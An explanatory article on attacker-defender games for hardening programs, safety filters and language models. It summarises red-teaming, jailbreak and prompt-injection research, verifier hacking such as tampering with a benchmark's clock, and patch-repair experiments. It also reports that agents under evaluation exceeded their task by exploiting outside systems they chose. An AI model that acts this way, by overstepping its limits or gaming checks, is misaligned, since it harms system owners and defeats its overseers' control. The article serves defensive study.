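# Attacker-defender games for hardening software, content-safety filters and AI models

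## What is an attacker-defender game?

An attacker-defender game is a procedure for hardening a computer system, which means making it harder to break or misuse. The attacker, an AI model or agent (a language model that can run commands, open files and browse), tries to make the system fail. The defender, another model or agent, resists the attack or repairs the weakness. They repeat this until the attacker stops finding weaknesses or the budget runs out. The system under attack is called the target, and the referee determines whether an attack succeeded. The referee can be a test run, a classifier or another language model. Names vary widely between fields. The attacker is also called the red team, hacker or jailbreaker, and the defender is also called the blue team, fixer or guard.

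Engineers have long attacked their own systems to improve them. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), who present a platform for matching attackers with defenders in *ACEA*, say that attacks and defences have mostly been developed separately. Developers tune an attacker against a fixed target, or they score a defence on a fixed list of attacks. Neither method measures how well a defence would work against an attacker that can respond to it.

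### Targets and attacks

Games of this kind have four main sorts of target: software, content-safety filters, language models, and the tests that score AI agents.

According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, a software vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. For example, a web shop has a vulnerability if any visitor can read other customers' orders. The CVE Program is an international effort to catalogue such flaws, and it gives each one a CVE number so that people can tell which flaw is meant. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) set its agents to find and repair ten of these flaws, including CVE-2022-30887 in a pharmacy management program. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw, such as a line that checks who is asking before the shop displays an order.

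Attacks on language models are usually text. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce content it is meant to refuse. For example, a user might ask for weapon-building instructions as part of a short story. Prompt injection typically comes from a third party, who hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. For example, an email might tell the agent to upload its user's files to an outside server; OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) includes a similar example. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "prompt injection" more broadly and calls this variety "indirect prompt injection". NIST also calls it "agent hijacking".

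Many developers screen prompts, responses or both with a guard model, a separate model or rule set that sits between the user and the language model. Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard, one of 18 guard models that *TRACE* (2026) compares, on 1.19 million prompts and responses with safety labels.

A benchmark verifier is the set of test scripts that scores an AI agent's work on a task. In KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics chips, the verifier checks that the code gives the right output and measures how long it takes. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent can tamper with the clock, making the verifier record an infinite speed-up for code that is no faster than before. The paper calls a verifier hackable if an agent can earn full reward without doing the task as instructed.

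### One round, step by step

A round begins with the attacker, which receives a goal and some degree of access to the target, then attacks. In the loop that Zhong and colleagues built, the attacker gets up to three attempts per round and can read the record of its earlier failures to avoid repeating them.

The next step is to judge whether the attack succeeded. Sometimes a mechanical test can decide this, but when the target is a verifier, passing it doesn't prove a hack, because an honest solution passes too. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a judging model that separates real hacks from legitimate solutions and from unexplained rewards. The defender never receives legitimate solutions as problems to fix.

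The defender then studies the successful attack and changes the target by editing the code, adding a rule to the filter or rewriting the test script. Last, someone has to check that the old attack fails and that the target still does its job. Zhong and colleagues assign the second check to a third role, the solver, which attempts the task honestly against the repaired verifier. If the solver passes, the repair stays; otherwise, the loop undoes it and sends the record of the failure to the defender. The next round starts from the latest accepted version.

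Two numbers describe how a game is going. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed. The benign pass rate is the share of legitimate requests or solutions that the hardened system still accepts. Some papers report its complement, the false positive rate. Either number means little alone, since a filter that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. A patch that crashes a program also stops every attack on it, so Huang and colleagues count a flaw as fixed only if the service still works.

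Attack success rates also need care when comparing papers. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, count the share of harmful objectives for which the target complies. An attacker allowed several attempts per objective will score higher on that measure than on a count of single attempts. A low rate may also reflect the target model's own refusals rather than the defence. In a thirty-round run by Shen and colleagues, a deliberately minimal defence got a perfect score without blocking anything, because the target model refused all thirty attacks unaided. They therefore report separately the share of rounds that the defence itself blocked or filtered, which was zero in this run.

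### A target with two holes

An invented example shows why one round is rarely enough. Suppose a company places a rule-based filter in front of its chatbot, and the filter has two independent holes. Harmful requests framed as fiction get through 80% of the time, and those in a language other than English get through 50% of the time. The attacker makes 100 attempts per round and always uses the easier of the holes still open. The filter accepts 98 of 100 legitimate requests.

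In round 1 the attacker uses the fiction hole for all 100 attempts, and 80 succeed. The defender drafts a rule that blocks every request for fiction. When the referee replays the attacks, none succeeds, but the filter also blocks 20 of the 100 legitimate requests because they ask for harmless stories. The defender narrows the rule to stories that contain a harmful request. The replayed attacks still fail and 97 of the legitimate requests pass, so the rule stays in place.

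The language hole is still as wide as it was at the start, although the replay alone would suggest that the work is done. Round 1 could not have revealed the hole, because the attacker had no reason to try it. In round 2 the attacker does have a reason, and 50 of its 100 attempts succeed. The defender then has the filter translate each request into English before applying the rules. In round 3 none of the attacker's attempts succeed, and the game stops.

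| State of the filter | Success rate of replayed attacks | Success rate of fresh attacks | Benign pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | – | 80% | 98% |
| Round 1, first draft (rejected) | 0% | not run | 78% |
| After round 1 | 0% | 50% | 97% |
| After round 2 | 0% | 0% | 96% |

The attack success rate here reflects the easiest open hole, not the number of open holes. If the defender had closed the language hole first, fresh attacks would still have succeeded 80% of the time, and a good repair would have looked useless. The gap between the replay and fresh columns is also why careful evaluations test a defence with held-out attacks, which played no part in building it.

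The assumption that an attacker keeps to the easiest route is a simplification, but it has some support. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained one model to draw offensive replies from another. Their most successful attacker got such replies more than 40% of the time, and 78% of its questions contained the same word. But a system can also have several independent holes. One task in SETA, a benchmark for agents that work in a command-line terminal, asks the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Zhong and colleagues found three unrelated ways to pass without doing so: fake software packages, a dummy process that imitates the display, and a counterfeit of the tool that reports the resolutions. Checking that the tool is genuine does not prevent the other two.

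### Red teaming, alternating rounds and co-training

People use "red teaming" for practices that differ in what changes between attacks. In a single red-teaming exercise, testers attack a system and record what they find, and nothing has to change between attacks. The developers may or may not act on the findings later. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) calls such an effort a campaign, whether people, models or both do the attacking, and lists as one limitation that a campaign captures risks at only one moment. With the attacker from the example, such an exercise would have ended after reporting the fiction hole.

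When rounds alternate, the attacker remains the same model but faces a repaired system after each success. Each repair pushes the attacker towards holes it had ignored.

In co-training, the attacker and defender play each other while a training algorithm updates the weights (the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves) of both. Like alternating rounds, co-training often proceeds in turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues freeze the defender while the attacker learns, then freeze the attacker while the defender learns, and swap every fixed number of steps. But the attacker in co-training learns from earlier play, whereas the attacker in alternating rounds does not, except through any notes in its prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues also train an attacker alone against a frozen defender, which improves the attacker but does not fix the defender's weaknesses.

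Strictly speaking, self-play is co-training in which one model, or copies of it, plays both attacker and defender. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present an example, Self-RedTeam, in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. OpenAI uses the term more loosely for its training of GPT‑Red, in which the defenders are separate models.

A related distinction concerns where the improvement ends up. In artefact hardening, the models' weights stay fixed and the game improves a thing outside them: a patch, a rule set, a test script. Anyone can read the result, and undo it if it turns out badly. The attacker and defender can be commercial models whose weights nobody outside the company can touch, and the developer can replace either with a newer one halfway through. In co-training the improvement sits in the weights. That suits a target which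 is itself a language model, where no list of rules could cover every phrasing, but it requires access to the weights, and Shen and colleagues note that this shuts out any participant that cannot offer it. An update to the weights may also alter behaviour that has nothing to do with the attack, so the check at the end of a round has to cast wider than it does for a patch. (A developer can also retrain a language model between rounds on the attacks that got through, with an attacker that never learns. That is neither artefact hardening nor co-training, although it is common practice.)

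Liu and colleagues argue for co-training on the grounds that an attacker working on a static model becomes expert in exploits that the next repair makes obsolete, while the defender always lags behind. This criticism is fair for exercises held months apart, but weaker for alternating rounds in which the attacker faces each repaired version immediately.

### Rewards, policies and equilibrium

Co-training uses reinforcement learning to update the players' weights based on wins and losses. A player's policy is the rule it uses to choose moves; for a language model, this is the set of probabilities it assigns to each possible continuation of a text. The referee scores the outcome of a move with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-reward moves more likely. OpenAI rewards GPT‑Red for causing a valid failure, such as a successful injection, and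 rewards the defender models for resisting the attack and completing their original task.

A game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains the other loses. The defender in such a game can prepare for the worst. Write L(D, A) for its loss when it uses defence D and the attacker uses attack A; in the example, the loss is the attack success rate. The defender then looks for

$$\min_{D}\ \max_{A}\ L(D, A)$$

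The inner maximum is the largest loss any attack can cause against a given defence, and the outer minimum picks the defence that makes this loss smallest. Suppose the filter could apply only one of its two new rules to each request. If it always applies the fiction rule, an attacker can use the language hole to cause a worst-case loss of 50%, compared with 80% if it always applies the language rule. A defender that must settle on one rule should therefore choose the fiction rule.

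A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies such that neither player can do better by changing its own policy alone. There is no equilibrium here if the defender always applies the same rule. If the filter applies the fiction rule, the attacker switches to foreign-language requests, the defender then prefers the language rule, the attacker goes back to fiction, and so on. There is an equilibrium when both sides randomise. If the filter applies the fiction rule with probability 8/13 and the language rule with probability 5/13, fiction attacks succeed at a rate of 80% × 5/13 and foreign-language attacks at 50% × 8/13. Both rates are about 31%, so the attacker gains nothing by preferring one kind of attack. If the attacker uses fiction with probability 5/13 and foreign-language requests otherwise, the defender also does equally well with either rule. Randomising cuts the defender's worst loss from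 50% to 31%. The chatbot is still not safe, because an equilibrium only means that neither side can improve its position with the moves it has, and attacks can still succeed often.

The min-max form entered this field through adversarial training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) searched for the small change to an image that most raised a classifier's loss, then trained the classifier on the altered image. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) had people attack a detector of offensive language, used the successful attacks to fix it, and repeated the cycle. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used a language model as the attacker and a classifier to judge the results, and proposed training the attacker and target together as future work.

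## How does the game find and patch software vulnerabilities?

The simplest version of the game for software hardens a program through alternating rounds of attack and patching. In Huang and colleagues' version, an attacking agent reports the flaws it exploits to a patching agent, then attacks the patched program. Both agents start every round with no memory of earlier rounds, so any lasting improvement has to be in the program's code.

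### The patched program as memory

Huang and colleagues describe their framework, RvB (red team versus blue team), as a sequential game of imperfect information. The target begins in a state $S_1$, and each repair moves it from $S_k$ to $S_{k+1}$. The state doubles as a record of play, because the code at round $k$ contains the results of every earlier attack and repair. The attacker can examine $S_k$ but cannot see $\pi_B$, the method by which the defender chooses its patches. In the model it therefore holds a belief

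$$b_k(\pi_B) = P(\pi_B \mid S_k)$$

which assigns a probability to each method the defender might be using, and it picks the attack with the highest expected payoff under that belief. After the next patch, Bayes' theorem turns $b_k$ into $b_{k+1}$.

An agent with no memory cannot make this belief update. Huang and colleagues reply that the environment compensates, because attacks that succeeded in $S_k$ no longer succeed in $S_{k+1}$, so an attacker facing the new state searches the same space as one that had updated its belief. This is only partly right. A forgetful attacker may still waste turns on attacks that patches have closed off, and having fewer working attacks to search for is not the same as knowing how the defender operates. A patch can also introduce a new vulnerability, which adds to the list of working attacks.

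From the model they derive a stronger claim, that the attacker's uncertainty never rises from one round to the next. They measure uncertainty by entropy, written $H$, which is zero when one possibility is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Their inequality is $H(b_{k+1}) \le H(b_k)$, and their ground for it is that mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another on average, cannot be negative. The words "on average" matter here. What follows from non-negative mutual information is

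$$\mathbb{E}\left[H(b_{k+1})\right] \le H(b_k)$$

where the expectation runs over everything the attacker might observe. A particular observation can leave it less certain than before.

Suppose the attacker is 90% sure that the defender merely filters the reported input, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the defender rewrites the whole faulty function. The entropy of this belief is 0.47 bits. The attacker now tries a variant of its old attack, which works with probability 0.9 against a filter and 0.1 against a rewritten function. If the variant works, which happens 82% of the time, the attacker becomes 99% sure of the filter and the entropy drops to about 0.1 bits. If it fails, which happens 18% of the time, the two explanations become equally likely and the entropy rises to 1 bit, the maximum for two possibilities. The average entropy over both outcomes is 0.26 bits, which is below 0.47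 as the theorem requires, even though a failure leaves the attacker more uncertain than before.

A second difficulty is that Huang and colleagues interpret the entropy as uncertainty about the best attack, but the best attack changes whenever the code does. The beliefs before and after a patch are then about different questions, so even the inequality for averages no longer applies. This matters little, because the experiments count exploits and repairs rather than measure entropy.

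### Ten flaws in a pharmacy program

In the code experiment, Huang and colleagues used Pharmacy Management System 1.0 as the target, a PHP web application with ten known vulnerabilities that they ran in an isolated container. The attacker was CAI, an open-source security agent. One of its components proposes routes of attack, another runs commands against the live application, and a third writes reports. CAI had 30 turns to probe the application. After a successful exploit, it reported the vulnerable file, the faulty lines of code, the root cause and the steps to reproduce the attack.

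The defender was Mini-SWE-Agent, a small agent for software engineering. It located the fault from the report, wrote a patch, restarted the container, and checked that the service still ran and that the flaw was gone, with up to three retries if the repair failed. Both agents ran on Gemini 3.0 Flash. The game lasted at most five rounds. It ended sooner if neither side produced a new finding, if the patching step itself failed to execute, or if the number of vulnerabilities stayed the same for three rounds in a row. The count could stay unchanged because the program was secure or because the attacker was stuck.

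The true defence success rate is the share of flaws that the defender fixes without breaking the service. Huang and colleagues describe the fake defence success rate as the share of cases in which the attack fails only because the patch broke the service, but their formula counts every failed attack, including those stopped by genuine repairs. The share they describe is the fake rate minus the true rate, which they report as the service disruption rate. If the attack fails in nine of ten cases and the service survives in three of those nine, the true rate is 30%, the fake rate is 90% and the disruption rate is 60%.

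By the fifth round, the true defence success rate had reached 90%, or nine of ten flaws. In a cooperative baseline, the defending agents worked without an opponent for up to the same number of rounds, and their score pooled the successes of all rounds. The game started below the baseline and overtook it in the third round, at 80%. It never disrupted the service, whereas the baseline's disruption rate went as high as 60%. The game also used fewer tokens (the fragments of text in which model usage is counted), 5.1 million against 6.3 million, because the defender spent less effort looking for the fault.

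Huang and colleagues also report that the attacker improved, citing a rise in its count of successful exploits from 5 to 7, but that rise does not show improvement. The count includes every distinct exploit found so far, so it cannot fall however badly the attacker plays. An attacker of constant ability would produce the same curve as it worked through a finite stock of flaws.

The result on service disruption is stronger than the small sample suggests. Both arms faced the same ten flaws, and at the baseline's worst reading, six cases favoured the game and none favoured the baseline. If neither method were better, all six would favour the same one about 3% of the time. The absolute rates are much less certain. The exact 95% confidence interval for nine successes in ten is about 55% to nearly 100%, and zero disruptions in ten cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%. Even these intervals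 are too narrow, since they treat the ten cases as independent, while flaws in one small application share its coding habits and framework. Results from a single PHP program also provide little evidence about memory errors in C or codebases too large for an agent to read. The framework's other experiment tested a filter against jailbreaks and doesn't help resolve these uncertainties.

The comparison also leaves the cause open. The winning defender had an opponent, but it also had a precise bug report that named the file and the faulty lines, and the execution logs led Huang and colleagues to credit those reports for the absence of destructive edits. A single good report might have done as much as five rounds of play. (That an attacker alone could prevent destructive patches is doubtful in any case, since a crashed service defeats the attack too.)

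### Training both sides on code

RvB does not improve its models, so it has to start from scratch on each new program. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) instead improves models by updating their weights. Its defender is a code reviewer that judges whether a proposed change introduces a security weakness, but does not repair anything. Its attacker acts as a programmer who hides a weakness in a change that otherwise works as intended.

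Before training, the researchers build a bank of sites where a weakness can be inserted. A site enters the bank only if a ready-made exploit works on a weakened copy of the application and does nothing on the original. The first bank has 60 sites in one bookmark manager. A larger bank adds six applications, among them a web shop and a medical records system, and has 186 sites. The attacker is given a site, a development task and a class of weakness, such as SQL injection (where a user's input ends up running as a database command), and never searches for flaws itself. On 70% of assignments it must hide one weakness of that class, and on the other 30% it must make a comparable edit that introduces none. Because the attacker writes both the harmful and the clean changes, the reviewer cannot win by learning to recognise code written by a model.

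Execution then checks the attacker's work. The change must apply to the code, the application must build, the existing tests must pass and the task must be complete. After that a real exploit runs against the live application, and it has to succeed if the assignment was to hide a weakness and fail if it was not. The attacker's reward is

$$R = F\,(1 - q)$$

where $F$ is 1 if the change passes every check and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is the average confidence that a committee of four frozen reviewers places in the right verdict. A broken change earns nothing, however well it deceives the committee. On a clean change the same formula pays the attacker for provoking false alarms, which supplies the reviewer with difficult innocent examples. The game is not zero-sum, because the attacker can lose its reward without any gain to the reviewer.

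Running the exploit avoids errors that a static analyser, a tool that inspects code without running it, would make. Pahwa and colleagues compared the two methods on 600 changes. The analyser flagged 18.3% of the changes that no exploit could trigger and missed 4.6% of those that an exploit could trigger. If the attacker's reward had depended on the analyser, the attacker would have been rewarded for weaknesses that do not exist. Running the exploit also shows the route it took from the point where outside input enters to the line where it does damage. The reviewer is trained with this route as a label, which annotators would struggle to supply. When the reviewer has the whole repository to search, part of its reward depends on naming those locations.

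#### Why each side is a population

A lone attacker and a lone defender tend to settle into one strategy each and stop learning. The defender's training reward doesn't reveal this, because it keeps rising when the attacker has merely stopped improving. Pahwa and colleagues therefore use four attackers and four defenders. Each is an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a shared frozen model. Every 50 rounds, a tournament scores the adapters on a side by their results and by how much their strategies differ from their neighbours'. The weakest is replaced with an altered copy of a stronger one or a blend of two.

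The population also provides a baseline for judging each attempt. Reinforcement learning needs one because a reward of 0.4 may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. Two attackers therefore receive the same task and face the same committee, and each one's score is its own reward minus the other's, which cancels out the difficulty of the task. In an example from the paper, one attacker puts the flaw in plain view, and the committee's average confidence is 0.68. The other hides it in a rarely used branch, which lowers the confidence to 0.32. Their rewards are 0.32 and 0.68, so their scores are −0.36 and +0.36.

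Subtracting a peer's reward removes what the two attempts share but adds the peer's own noise. If $m$ adapters face the same task and their rewards have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the score changes by the factor

$$(1-\rho)\,\frac{m}{m-1}$$

compared with subtracting a fixed average. With two adapters, the method reduces variance only if the correlation exceeds one half. Pahwa and colleagues measured 0.60, which predicts a factor of 0.80, and observed 0.77. The margin is thin.

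#### What the training added

The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful changes that the reviewer flags and the share of clean changes that it passes. Guessing scores 50%. After training on the bookmark manager alone, the best reviewer, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 87.0% on new changes to that application and 64.8% on four applications it had never seen, written in Go, PHP and Elixir.

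| How the reviewer learned | Balanced accuracy on unseen applications |
|---|---|
| No security training | 55.9% |
| Supervised examples only | 59.3% |
| Against a frozen attacker | 60.8% |
| One attacker and one defender, co-trained | 61.4% |
| Majority vote of four separately trained pairs | 62.2% |
| Populations, each score relative to a general average | 62.5% |
| Populations, each score relative to a peer on the same task | 64.8% |

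Training against a frozen opponent yielded 1.5 of the 5.5 points gained over supervised training, so most of the benefit depends on an attacker that adapts. Pahwa and colleagues overstate this slightly when they write that the gain vanishes against a frozen opponent. The same pattern holds in a second experiment, where the algorithm trains a guard against jailbreaks. The final attacker succeeded in 18.6% of attempts against a guard trained on a frozen attacker, and in 9.3% against one trained alongside an adapting attacker.

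Co-training a single pair is hardly better than using the frozen attacker, so training both sides at once is not enough either. Moving from one pair to populations adds about a point, and comparison with a peer adds another 2.3. Another control had each adapter attempt a task twice and compared the two attempts. This gave a steadier score than the peer method but a worse reviewer, at 62.4%, apparently because each adapter saw only half as many different tasks for the same number of exploit runs. Variety within the population also matters. Without the tournament's removals and diversity bonus, accuracy fell by 1.2 points, and five of twelve training runs collapsed instead of one.

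Two more controls are relevant to RvB's decision to keep the weights fixed. With frozen weights and a growing library of written advice, the same small model reached 60.5% on unseen applications. Claude Opus 4.8, a far larger Anthropic model that has since had successors, reached 60.4% with the same method. The trained reviewer beat both by only about 4 points on unseen applications, but it beat Claude by nearly 16 on the application it had trained on. These controls tested a reviewer's skill, so they do not show that fixed weights are a handicap when the game's product is a patched program.

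The training helps the reviewer find published vulnerabilities, but it still misses most of them. The VulnGym benchmark contains published vulnerabilities from 23 code repositories, and a reviewer gets credit only if it locates both the entry point and the dangerous operation to within five lines. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the larger bank found 23 of 172 vulnerabilities, compared with 7 before any training and 10 after supervised training. In the hardest group, the trained model found one of 31, while Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model without this training, found four and the strongest published agent found seven.

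False alarms are the other obstacle. On its most familiar application, the reviewer catches 84% of harmful changes and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Pahwa and colleagues calculate that if one change in a hundred were harmful, fewer than 8% of its alerts would be correct. The fixed list of weakness classes also limits the game, because the attacker learns only new ways to conceal known kinds of flaw and does not create flaws that build up over several separate changes.

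### A working exploit as the guide

*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) returns to repairing programs with models whose weights stay fixed, and its experiment can separate the two explanations that RvB does not. The system starts with a finding, typically a suspected path from some input to a dangerous operation. The attacker must first turn the finding into a working exploit. If it cannot, the system stops, because a finding should be reproduced before anyone patches it. Otherwise, the defender repairs the program until the exploit fails, and the attacker searches the repaired program for a different exploit of the same vulnerability. The patch must block each new exploit from then on. This cycle can run up to four times.

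A patch can stop the reported attack but leave the vulnerability in place, as happened with plexus-utils, a Java library. In 2016 its developers tried to fix a flaw that let an archive write files outside the folder where a program unpacked it. Their new check compared file paths as text, so it still accepted a neighbouring folder whose name began with the intended folder's name. The project did not fix this until more than nine years later.

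The referee in P2PATCH is a program that runs the exploits and classifies each result as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. Timeouts, failed builds and missing test equipment count as inconclusive and earn neither side any credit. Without this third category, a patch that stopped the application from building would count as a success, much like the cases counted in RvB's "fake" defence rate. The system also restores any product code that the attacker alters and any exploit that the defender alters, so neither can win by tampering.

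Iranmanesh and colleagues tested the system on 101 published vulnerabilities in 61 Java, C and C++ projects, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as both attacker and defender. In 41 runs, the attacker broke a patch that had blocked the original exploit. Its success rate did not fall in later rounds. Over the four rounds, it found a new exploit in 41%, 37%, 53% and 50% of the runs that reached each one. The last two figures are based on 15 and 8 runs, and the vulnerabilities that last that long are presumably harder to patch. The system rejects exact repeats of old exploits but does not check whether a new one differs in substance, so 41% is an upper limit on the share of runs with a genuinely new bypass.

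The researchers wrote 390 held-out attacks, which neither agent saw, to score the final patches. The project's official fix blocks 324 of them. The other 66, spread over 40 of the vulnerabilities, succeed even after the official fix. The table gives the average share of held-out attacks blocked, counting a vulnerability without an accepted patch as zero.

| Repair procedure | Attacks the official fix blocks | Attacks that survive the official fix |
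|---|---|---|
| One pass from the finding | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| With a first working exploit | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| With repeated attacks on the patch | 84.7% | 62.5% |

The middle row shows the effect of a first exploit alone, a comparison that RvB lacks. The first exploit helped slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. Repeated attacks brought a larger improvement, which was statistically significant on both measures, and did not lower any patch's score. In one case the first exploit made the patch worse, because the defender focused on a single route that archive files could take, while the one-pass repair had covered several. The evidence therefore favours repeated attacks over a single exploit, at least for making patches complete. It does not establish what prevented service disruption in the pharmacy program. The one-pass baseline here was given the location of the suspected fault,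 which RvB's baseline had to find.

On the attacks that official fixes block, 81 of the 101 vulnerabilities scored the same with one pass as with P2PATCH's full procedure. Most of the gain on surviving attacks came from the first two rounds. The full procedure raised the average cost per vulnerability from $0.45 to $2.09, whereas RvB cost less than its baseline. These findings are compatible because RvB's baseline ran for as many rounds as the game did, while P2PATCH's stopped after one.

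Results varied across the four models tested. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, found bypasses in 47% of runs, and its patches blocked 92.1% and 79.5% of the two sets of held-out attacks. GPT-5.6-luna blocked 59.4% and 40.0%, mainly because it ended without an accepted patch for 35 vulnerabilities. Where it did produce an accepted patch, it blocked 90.9% and 66.7%, second only to GLM 5.2. In 26 of the 35 failures, the patch passed every automatic check but was rejected by two human reviewers who did not know which model had written it, so the automatic checks did not replace human judgement here. A patch may also still be exploitable when the attacker can't find another exploit. With Haiku, an average of about 15% of the attacks that official fixes block still got through.

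### Where automated repair stands

Outside such experiments, agents already find and fix vulnerabilities in widely used software without human help. In *SoK*, a systematic review from November 2026, Lbath, Suri and colleagues rate the demonstrated ability of language-model systems to discover vulnerabilities, validate them (usually with a working exploit), patch them, and validate the patches. Their scale of autonomy has six levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars. At the fifth level the agent completes the task on a given target without intervention, and at the sixth it also chooses its targets. They rate accuracy separately, by the share of delivered results that are correct. "Capable" means that most are correct, and "expert" means that the share is as high as a human expert's, or about nine in ten where no expert rate exists.

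| Task | First unaided, capable | First unaided, expert | First open-weight system, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | June 2025 | August 2025 | April 2026 |
| Validation | June 2025 | August 2025 | April 2026 |
| Patching | October 2025 | September 2026 | August 2026, by inference from benchmarks |
| Patch validation | October 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026, on a benchmark only |

In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached expert accuracy at finding vulnerabilities in code that specialists had examined for years. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed. Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair service for selected partners, had to withdraw only 0.53% of its fixes. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating went beyond what they were asked to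 do, finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in outside systems that they had chosen themselves.

The bottleneck for defenders may therefore now be fixing flaws rather than finding them. Lbath and colleagues count 89,749 newly published CVE records from January to October 2026, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. But in a sample of disclosures through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to vendors, the median time from report to fix has stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. Outside maintainers fix 5 to 26% of the reports from programmes that send them in bulk, and 58 to 94% of those from programmes that select their reports carefully. These programmes also differ in their targets and in the severity of the flaws they report, so the way they deliver reports may not explain the whole gap. However, three vendors that searched their own code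 shipped many times more fixes than before, which is consistent with a benefit from having attacker and defender in the same organisation, where every finding goes straight to someone who can change the code.

Patch validation is the least measured of the four tasks, since few developers publish how many of their patches turn out to be correct. An attacker-defender game also depends most on this step, because a wrong verdict ends the game early. P2PATCH's comparison with LoopRepair, an earlier repair system, shows how a lenient check can accept inadequate patches. LoopRepair tests each patch against a single crashing input, and it accepted its own patch for 30 of 40 vulnerabilities. When Iranmanesh and colleagues ran their held-out attacks on the 39 vulnerabilities that they could measure, only 10 patches blocked every attack that the official fix blocks. A language model can instead judge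 patches by reading them. On a benchmark of real fixes, such a judge agreed with a careful human reader in 85% of cases. Lbath and colleagues list building validators with known error rates among the field's open problems.

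## How does the game tune a content-safety filter?

A defender can test a software patch by rerunning the old exploit. Content-safety filters are harder to test because a harmful request can take many forms, and many harmless requests resemble it. After an attack gets through, the defender can change the filter's written rules, add to the store of past cases the filter learns from, or retrain a guard model. When the filter protects an AI agent, the defender also has to consider what an attacker can learn from its refusals.

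### Written rules

The second RvB experiment hardened a filter built with NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit for writing rules about what a chatbot may accept. As with the pharmacy program, the experiment changed no model weights. Huang and colleagues placed Qwen2-7B-Instruct behind the filter. They chose this small model because it refuses little on its own, which left most of the blocking to the filter.

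The attacker started with harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. It used Composition-of-Principles, in which one model combines human-written attack principles into a strategy and a second model writes the jailbreak. A judging model checked that the target's reply served the original harmful aim and had not drifted to another topic. The attacker could refine its strategy up to three times per request and make up to ten attempts with each strategy.

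The defender, GPT-4o-mini, received the jailbreaks that had worked. It looked for patterns they shared, wrote general rules against those patterns and added them to the existing rules. Another model then wrote three harmless prompts for every harmful one, to check that the new rules did not block legitimate use.

Over four rounds, the defence success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which the attacker found no working jailbreak, rose from 0% to 45%. Successful attacks also took more attempts, averaging 1.50 at the start and 11.09 in the last round, excluding requests on which the attacker failed altogether. The estimated cost of a round rose accordingly, from $1.00 to $4.31. By the paper's definition, each round's attacks face the rules written in the previous round, so the 45% describes the filter after three updates. The fourth update was not tested against new attacks.

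Huang and colleagues report a false positive rate close to zero throughout, but they measured it on the same generated prompts that they used to check the rules, so the test was lenient. They also replayed old jailbreaks, and newer versions of the filter stopped more of them, including those from the first round. Although the rules accumulated, this was not guaranteed, because a language model has to apply the whole list and could have failed to apply early rules as the list grew.

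The researchers also tested the first and last filters against unseen attacks, using prompts from four other benchmarks. The last filter did better on all four, blocking 99% of prompts on JailbreakBench and 100% on AdvBench. But the first filter had already blocked 96% on JailbreakBench, and with a sample of 100, chance could easily produce a difference of three prompts. Comparing the first filter's own two tests is more informative. It blocked 96% of a fixed list but none of the attacks from an opponent that could try again. A high score on a fixed list is therefore weak evidence of how well a filter will do in the game.

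A rule list can also shrink. The defender that Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, describe can broaden a rule, narrow it, merge it with a similar one or delete it. An edit survives only if the filter's F1 score does not fall. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, with recall $R$, the share of harmful conversations that the filter flags:

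$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Using 100 labelled conversations, Lattice reduced its rules from 23 to 6 and raised its F1 on those conversations from 82% to 93%. On 652 held-out conversations, its F1 was 91%, compared with 87% for NeMo Guardrails with fixed rules and 66% for Llama Guard, Meta's guard model. Lattice and NeMo both caught 93% of the harmful conversations, but their precision figures imply that Lattice flagged about 10% of the harmless ones and NeMo about 20%.

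Lattice's adversarial stage looks for conversations that a general safety check flags but the specialised rules miss. An attacker model then writes variants of each. In a run on 100 conversations about ethics, this stage found 8 gaps, produced 24 variants and led to 5 rule changes, and F1 rose from 86% to 93%. The rule for accepting edits needs labelled data because it relies on F1, although Broadhurst and colleagues present the stage as working on unlabelled data. They also leave sophisticated jailbreaks to future work. Their 91% cannot be compared with RvB's 45%, because no one was trying to defeat the filter in the test that produced the 91%.

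### A store of past cases

A filter can rewrite a suspicious request instead of passing or blocking it, as the guard does in *EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026). A small classifier first sorts incoming requests, and those it labels safe go straight to the target model. For each of the others, the guard writes a defence prompt that summarises what the user wants, lists the risky elements, and specifies what the target should refuse and what it can still answer. The target receives this prompt in place of the original request.

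A scoring model then rates the target's reply from 1, for full compliance with a harmful request, to 10. If the score is 8.5 or higher, the user receives the reply. Otherwise, the guard tries to write a better defence prompt based on its most recent failures.

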